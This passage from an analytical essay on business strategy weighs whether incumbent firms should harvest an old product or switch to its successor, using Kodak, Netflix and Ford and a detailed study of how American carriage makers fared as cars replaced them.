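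A fairly small niche can change the decision. If the example firm's profit of 100 decays by 25% a year, harvesting is worth 286 and switching is worth 500. If 20 of the 100 instead comes from customers who will never leave, and the other 80 decays at the same rate, harvesting is worth 200 + 229 = 429. If 30 is permanent, harvesting is worth 300 + 200 = 500, the same as switching. The firm therefore needs to know how much of its profit comes from customers for whom the old product is still better.

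Managers can also think they are winning when their technology is in retreat. Daniel Snow studied carburettors, which mix fuel and air in an engine, as electronic fuel injection replaced them. McGrath summarises two reasons from his research why an old technology often seems to improve late in its life. The uses in which it performs worst switch first, so the average performance of the remaining uses rises even if nothing has improved. The old technology may also borrow parts developed for the new one, which is a real improvement, but the new technology can use those parts too.

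Adner and Snow describe staying with the old technology as a choice that can be rational and deliberate. It is hard for managers, though, because a firm in retreat has to cut its costs to match a much smaller market, close parts of the business that still cover their running costs, and return cash to shareholders that it could have spent on more exciting projects. Jensen's argument about free cash flow suggests that many managers will avoid this even when it is the best choice.

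### What the cases can prove

| Case | Baseline of the old product | Successor's margin | Rivals | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak | Level until 2000, then collapsed | Negative, then thin | Over 70 camera makers by 1998 | Invested early in digital and kept film | Bankrupt in 2012 |
| Fujifilm | Same collapse | Thin in cameras, better in other businesses | Same camera makers | Moved skills and cash into other products | Survived as a large firm |
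| Intel | Close to zero by 1985 | High | Many in memory, fewer in microprocessors | Left memory | Loss in 1986, then dominance |
| Netflix | Fell about 19% a year from 2012 | Low at first, rose with scale | Few large ones until 2019 | Sold both and harvested DVDs | Shares crashed, then streaming grew |
| Ford | Profitable in 2025 | Heavy losses | Tesla and many carmakers | Built ahead of demand | $19.5 billion of charges |

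The five cases in this table cannot establish a rule such as "switch only if the successor's margin will be high", though that rule is plausible. Authors chose these cases because the results were dramatic, and everyone now describes the margins, rivals and choices knowing how each case turned out.

Suppose 100 incumbents each face a successor to their product, and 60 harvest while 40 switch. Of the 60 harvesters, 15 collapse and 45 shrink quietly while paying good dividends. Of the 40 switchers, 10 succeed and 30 lose money and give up. If business books cover only the collapses and the successes, readers will learn about 15 harvesters that all failed and 10 switchers that all succeeded, even though three quarters of the harvesters did well and three quarters of the switchers did badly.

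Big write-downs such as Ford's partly correct this bias, because a failed switch on that scale makes the news. Smaller failed switches often go unnoticed in a company's accounts, and a firm that returned its cash and closed has no one left to describe what it did.

How a decision looks also depends on when it is judged. In December 2011, Netflix seemed to have ruined itself by neglecting its DVD customers. In 2005, Kodak seemed to have switched successfully, with the best-selling digital cameras in America. Ford's investment may look better in 2035 than it does now, or much worse. As with Toyota's bet on hybrids, we can't tell from any of these judgements whether the decision was sensible at the time.

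Each result also has several causes. Debt, the cost of closing factories, the smartphone and a costly move into printers all contributed to Kodak's bankruptcy. Comparing Kodak with Fujifilm helps because both faced the same fall in demand, but they also differed in size, debt and the other businesses they owned. Any of these differences could explain why their results diverged.

Cases are better at disproving general claims than at establishing them. Kodak's case refutes the claim that incumbents fail only because they do not see the successor coming, and Netflix shows that a firm can harvest and switch at the same time. Cases can also reveal a mechanism worth measuring elsewhere, such as the fixed costs that made film so hard to shrink. To estimate how often harvesting or switching pays, a researcher has to list every firm that faced the successor before looking at what happened to any of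 them, as Igami did with the disk drive makers. The researcher then has to count the money each firm paid out as well as whether it survived.

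## The horse-and-buggy comparison and what happened to carriage makers

The move from carriages to cars is the most widely told case. It also has much of the record of firms that the other cases lack, because researchers have traced the companies that sold cars in the United States, including the hundreds that failed.

### From whip makers to AI

By 1941 the buggy whip, used on carriage horses, was a standard example of a doomed product. A handbook for foremen remarked that year that low prices could not have saved the industry. *Whipping boy?* (2010), a post on the blog Throw Grammar from the Train, collects this and other early uses of the phrase. In 1959 the business writer Eugene Von Fange argued that whip makers would have survived if they had understood that their real business was getting more output from whatever moved the family vehicle.

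Theodore Levitt, who taught marketing at Harvard, made the same point a year later in his essay "Marketing Myopia". He thought a company should define its business by the need it serves, so a railway is in the transport business, not just the train business. A whip maker that saw itself as part of the transport business might have gone on to make fan belts or air cleaners. Levitt mentioned whip makers only in passing, as "the classic example", and did not examine a real one.

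Blank moved the story to carriage makers in July 2025 and applied it to AI. By his count, the United States had more than 4,000 carriage and wagon makers in the early twentieth century, and only Studebaker became a car company. He tells chief executives that they are deciding whether to be Studebaker or one of the other 3,999. The argument has four steps:

1. The car was certain to replace the carriage.
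2. Carriage makers could see this but refused to act, out of pride in their craft or concern for current sales.
3. A carriage maker that switched would have done well.
4. Leaders facing AI are in the same position, so they should switch.

Blank's own list of causes weakens the second step because it implies that many carriage firms were unable to switch, rather than unwilling. He says that most small and medium-sized firms lacked the money to retool or could not raise it in time, and that skills in wood and leather did not transfer easily to engines.

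### How many carriage makers tried

The count of one is wrong if it means firms that moved into cars. The Census Bureau's *The Carriage and Wagon Industry*, a report on 1909, explains that the Bureau had moved many establishments from earlier carriage counts to the car industry's figures because they had turned wholly or partly to making cars. Some of the firms that vanished from the carriage trade had therefore done what Blank says they should have. The firms still counted as carriage makers made 544 cars in 1909, worth a little over $1,000 each. Wheels That Won the West's *From Wagons to Trains, Planes, & Automobiles* lists Mitchell, Flint, Kentucky and Stoughton among the wagon brands that took up some part of the car trade.

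Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, traced the backgrounds of all 725 firms that began selling cars to the American public between 1895 and 1966. He then estimated how each background affected a firm's risk of leaving the industry in a given year, compared with that of a newcomer with no relevant background.

| Origin of the car maker | Number of firms | Yearly risk of exit |
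|---|---|---|
| Existing firm from another trade | 120 | 34% lower |
| – if that trade was carriages, bicycles or engines | | 56% lower |
| New firm founded by the head of a firm in another trade | 108 | 39% lower |
| – if that trade was carriages, bicycles or engines | | 52% lower |
| New firm founded by someone from another car maker | 145 | 43% lower |
| New firm with none of these backgrounds | 352 | Basis for comparison |

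In Klepper's model, being an existing firm has a coefficient of −0.41 and coming from a closely related trade adds another −0.41, so a firm with both has e^(−0.82) = 0.44 times a newcomer's risk of exit. For firms that entered by 1904 outside the Detroit area, his estimates imply that an inexperienced newcomer had about a 19% chance of lasting ten years, compared with about 48% for a carriage, bicycle or engine maker. The extra benefit of a related trade is statistically significant for existing firms but not for new firms founded by people from those trades.

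Klepper did not estimate the effect of carriages alone. In *The fates of de novo and de alio producers* (1996), Carroll, Bigelow and colleagues expected engine makers to do better than carriage and bicycle makers, but found the opposite. They also found that firms from other trades outlived start-ups, but that this advantage shrank over time, whereas it persisted in Klepper's data.

Neither result proves that the carriage makers that stayed out would have done equally well had they entered, because those that entered were probably richer and better run. The studies also measure survival, not profit, and a firm with income from wagons could keep a loss-making car business open longer than a start-up could.

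The share of carriage makers that tried making cars depends heavily on which firms count as carriage makers. Klepper does not say how many of his 120 existing firms came from the trade. If half did, those 60 firms were 1.5% of Blank's 4,000. But most of the 4,000 were workshops, and a village wheelwright who did not found a car company had not missed an opportunity in any useful sense. The Census Bureau counted 5,492 establishments in 1909, including makers of parts. Of these, 79% produced less than $20,000 worth of goods a year, and more than half employed one to five people. Only 311 produced $100,000 worth or more, and 60 firms would be about a fifth of that number.

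Blank's figure is closer to the truth if it means carriage makers that were still making cars decades later. But almost no car makers lasted that long, whatever business they started in. The number of American producers fell from 272 in 1909 to nine in 1941.

### Studebaker and Durant

Studebaker's switch from wagons to cars took more than twenty years. In 1898 its directors approved $4,000 for work on an electric car. It began selling electric cars in 1902 and petrol cars in 1904, with engines and chassis from another company. It then agreed to sell cars made by E-M-F, a young Detroit firm, through its own dealers, and by 1911 it had bought E-M-F. Studebaker kept building wagons until 1920, when it sold the equipment and patterns to the Kentucky Wagon company.

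Blank stresses that Studebaker retooled its factories and retrained its workers, but Klepper attributes its rise in the car industry to its purchase of E-M-F, whose founders included former employees of Ford and Cadillac. Studebaker contributed money, a trusted name and a dealer network, and bought much of the knowledge it lacked. It also started with the wrong technology, electric cars, which it stopped making after about a decade. Because it had invested in stages, the mistake cost it little money.

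Blank also says that founders, not hired managers, drove the change at each company that survived. At Studebaker the main advocate of cars was Frederick Fish, a lawyer who had married into the family.

William Durant, who ran the Durant-Dort Carriage Company in Flint, Michigan, had once complained that cars were smelly, noisy and dangerous. In 1904 James Whiting, the head of another carriage maker, the Flint Wagon Works, asked him to take charge of Buick, a struggling car company that Whiting had bought. Durant put carriage money into Buick. By 1907 Buick was the second-largest American car maker, and in 1908 Durant used it to found General Motors. Durant-Dort went on making carriages until 1917. Durant's partner, Dallas Dort, started a car company in 1915, but it closed in 1924.

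Durant-Dort is one of the 3,999 failures in Blank's headline count because it never made a car. Its owners would probably have disagreed, since they collected profits from carriages for as long as people bought them and invested in cars through a separate company. A shareholder who can own the entrant would want the same. Durant could do this without changing the firm because he was an owner and not just a manager.

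Many others in the trade made the same move. *Competitors, Complementors, Parents and Places* (Cabral, Wang and Xu, 2013) found that 52% of 771 car makers had a founder with experience in a related industry such as carriages. The share in Klepper's first two groups was lower, at 31%, partly because he counted only firms that kept their names and only founders who had been in charge of a firm. The 2013 paper also found that a region with 10% more carriage workers in 1905 gained about 5% more new car firms a year, after allowing for population, income and local supplies of materials such as steel and timber. That count leaves out firms founded by people from other car makers. The estimate is imprecise, but shipbuilding, which the writer Jane Jacobs had credited with helping Detroit's car industry to grow, showed no such effect.

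Klepper (2002), in *The capabilities of new firms and the evolution of the US automobile*, reports that firms founded by people from the leading car makers outperformed all others and came to dominate the industry. In his 2001 estimates, having a founder from the country's largest car producer lowered a new firm's yearly risk of exit by about 60%, or by about 75% if that producer made cars for 40 years in total. Experience in an older industry helped, but within a few years the best training came from the car industry itself.

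### Why parts makers adapted

In 2010 Randall Stross, a business professor, argued in The New York Times that the buggy whip was a poor example of a business disrupted by innovation. Techdirt's *Buggy Whips Not The Perfect Analogy Of Businesses Disrupted By Innovation?* quotes the part of his article that relies on Thomas Kinney, a historian of the carriage trade. Kinney said that the businesses that adapted best were "not the carriage makers, but the carriage parts makers". Timken, for example, sold roller bearings for wagon wheels in the 1890s that worked equally well in cars. Kinney thought a company survived because it had technical expertise that car makers needed, not because it saw itself as being in personal transportation.

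Techdirt, a technology news site, replied that Timken proves the usual moral because the company did not tie itself to one final product, whereas the whip makers did. Stross had said that whip makers never had a chance to adapt. Techdirt objected that the success of other suppliers does not show this, but accepted that whether whip makers could have adapted remains an open question.

Timken's success supports Kinney's argument more than Levitt's. Bearings fit almost anything that turns, so Timken could sell to wagon makers and car makers at the same time, without guessing which would win or sacrificing an old product. A whip maker that redefined its business as transport would still have known only how to make whips, and would have had to start from nothing to make fan belts. Levitt's question about which need a firm serves is therefore less useful than asking which of its skills the makers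 of the successor product will have to buy. Fujifilm, for example, used its knowledge of film coatings to make parts for flat screens.

Skills that carry over to a new industry may stay useful only for a while. Early cars had wooden frames, leaf springs and upholstery like those of carriages, so coachbuilders' skills were useful in making them. As cars became faster and heavier, makers replaced the wooden bodies with pressed steel. The Fisher brothers, who had worked at a carriage firm, adapted to this change. They founded a company in 1908 to make car bodies, became known for closed steel ones, and sold General Motors a controlling stake in 1919. A coachbuilder that kept to wood would have done well in the car industry for about a decade and then lost its market again.

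### Knowing that cars would win

We now know that cars replaced carriages and that petrol cars beat the alternatives, but in 1900 American factories made more steam cars and more electric cars than petrol ones. A carriage maker who correctly predicted that cars would replace carriages still had to choose an engine, a design and a price.

Even firms that correctly bet on cars had poor odds of becoming leaders. Cabral and colleagues found that only 6% of the 771 car makers ever ranked among the leading producers. Suppose a carriage maker had to spend 300 to enter, had a 6% chance of becoming a leader, and would earn nothing otherwise. Becoming a leader would have to be worth more than 300 ÷ 0.06 = 5,000 for entry to pay. If the firm's experience doubled its chance, becoming a leader would still have to be worth more than 2,500.

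Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, counts far more attempts because he includes very small producers. He reports 2,149 American car makers between 1885 and 1981, and more than 3,000 other organised attempts that never reached production. He also shows that winners were hard to spot early. Ignoring firms that made fewer than ten cars a year would have left out Buick, Olds and Packard in their first years. Williamson, founded in 1907 with $100,000 of capital, would have looked like a serious competitor, but it never made a car.

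The comparison may or may not fit AI. Some of today's leaders can see the successor to their product more clearly than a carriage maker could in 1900, because hundreds of millions of people already use it. But they could know that a technology will win without knowing which version of it will make money, or for whom.

### A slow decline and a short time to enter

The carriage trade shrank slowly for years and then collapsed. An index of physical output from the NBER, an American economic research institute, gives these average rates:

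| Period | Yearly change in output of carriages, wagons and sleighs |
|---|---|
| 1904–1909 | −0.9% |
| 1909–1914 | −3.4% |
| 1914–1919 | −10.4% |
| 1919–1921 | −47% |

A recession made the last figure worse, since car output also fell between 1919 and 1921. The number of establishments fell too, from 5,492 in 1909 to 5,057 in 1914 and 2,544 in 1919, according to the Census Bureau's *Carriages and Wagons and Materials* (1922). Nearly half of those left in 1919 did only repairs.

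Suppose a carriage maker earned 100 in 1904, its profit then followed the index, and it earned nothing after 1921. At a discount rate of 10%, its future profit was worth about 670 in 1904, two thirds of the value of earning 100 a year forever. Fixed costs would have made profit fall faster than output, as they did with Kodak's film. But even if profit had stopped after 1914, it would have been worth about 575. In both cases, the example firm would have done better to harvest than to switch at once, which would have brought it 500. A carriage maker that closed in 1921 may have served its owners well, although Blank counts it as a failure.

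Not all carriage makers were harvesting, however. Between 1904 and 1909 the trade's vehicle output fell by 11%, while the engine and motor power in its factories rose by 19%. Part of that rise came from replacing steam engines with electric motors, but it still suggests that many firms were investing in the old product. Those firms would have received less than the figures above.

Because carriage sales declined slowly, a carriage maker that waited for its own sales to fall before acting would have missed the best years to enter the car industry. In 1909 carriage output was still only 4% below its 1904 level, but the number of new entrants to the car industry had already peaked, at 82 in 1907. It averaged only 15 a year from 1911 to 1922. Klepper estimates that, compared with firms that entered after 1909, the yearly risk of exit at age fifteen was 76% lower for firms that entered before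 1905 and 48% lower for firms that entered between 1905 and 1909.

This part of the story supports Blank's warning. Most carriage makers could not follow the plan that looked best for the example firm, to harvest for some years and then switch, because the car market had filled up by the time the carriage market failed. They had to try cars early or leave them to others. For an incumbent today, the number of firms entering the successor's market, and how long they last, may be a better guide to the deadline for switching than the incumbent's own sales.

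### No dominant carriage maker

The greatest difference between carriage makers and a dominant firm is market share. Blank calls Studebaker the largest wagon maker in the world, and Cabral and colleagues call Durant-Dort the largest American maker of horse-drawn vehicles, but neither dominated the trade. Studebaker claimed in about 1904 that it could make 100,000 vehicles a year, according to Wheels That Won the West's *Production Capacities of Wagon Builders*. The industry made 1.71 million that year, so even at full capacity Studebaker would have had about 6% of the market.

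Studebaker's share of the carriage market was so small that cannibalisation hardly mattered. Suppose it sold cars to 100 people who would otherwise have bought carriages, choosing among carriage makers in proportion to market share. Studebaker would have lost about six carriage sales, and its rivals 94. A firm with 90% of its market, as Google had in American search, would lose 90 sales and its rivals ten. On this measure, the largest carriage maker in the country was much closer to an entrant than to a dominant firm.

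Carriage makers did not have monopoly profits to protect either. Blank describes their business as low-volume and high-margin, but according to Kinney, a buggy cost $150 in 1860 and a lighter, better-equipped one cost $20 by 1900. Competition had pushed prices down before the car arrived. This left most firms with little cash for a risky new product, whereas a dominant firm usually has plenty.

Most carriage makers therefore stayed out of cars for reasons that had little to do with the replacement effect. They were small, they lacked the skills or the money, or they judged the odds to be bad. We can learn something from their history about how quickly an old market can disappear and how much relevant experience is worth, but almost nothing about whether a dominant firm should give up profit on its own product to replace it.
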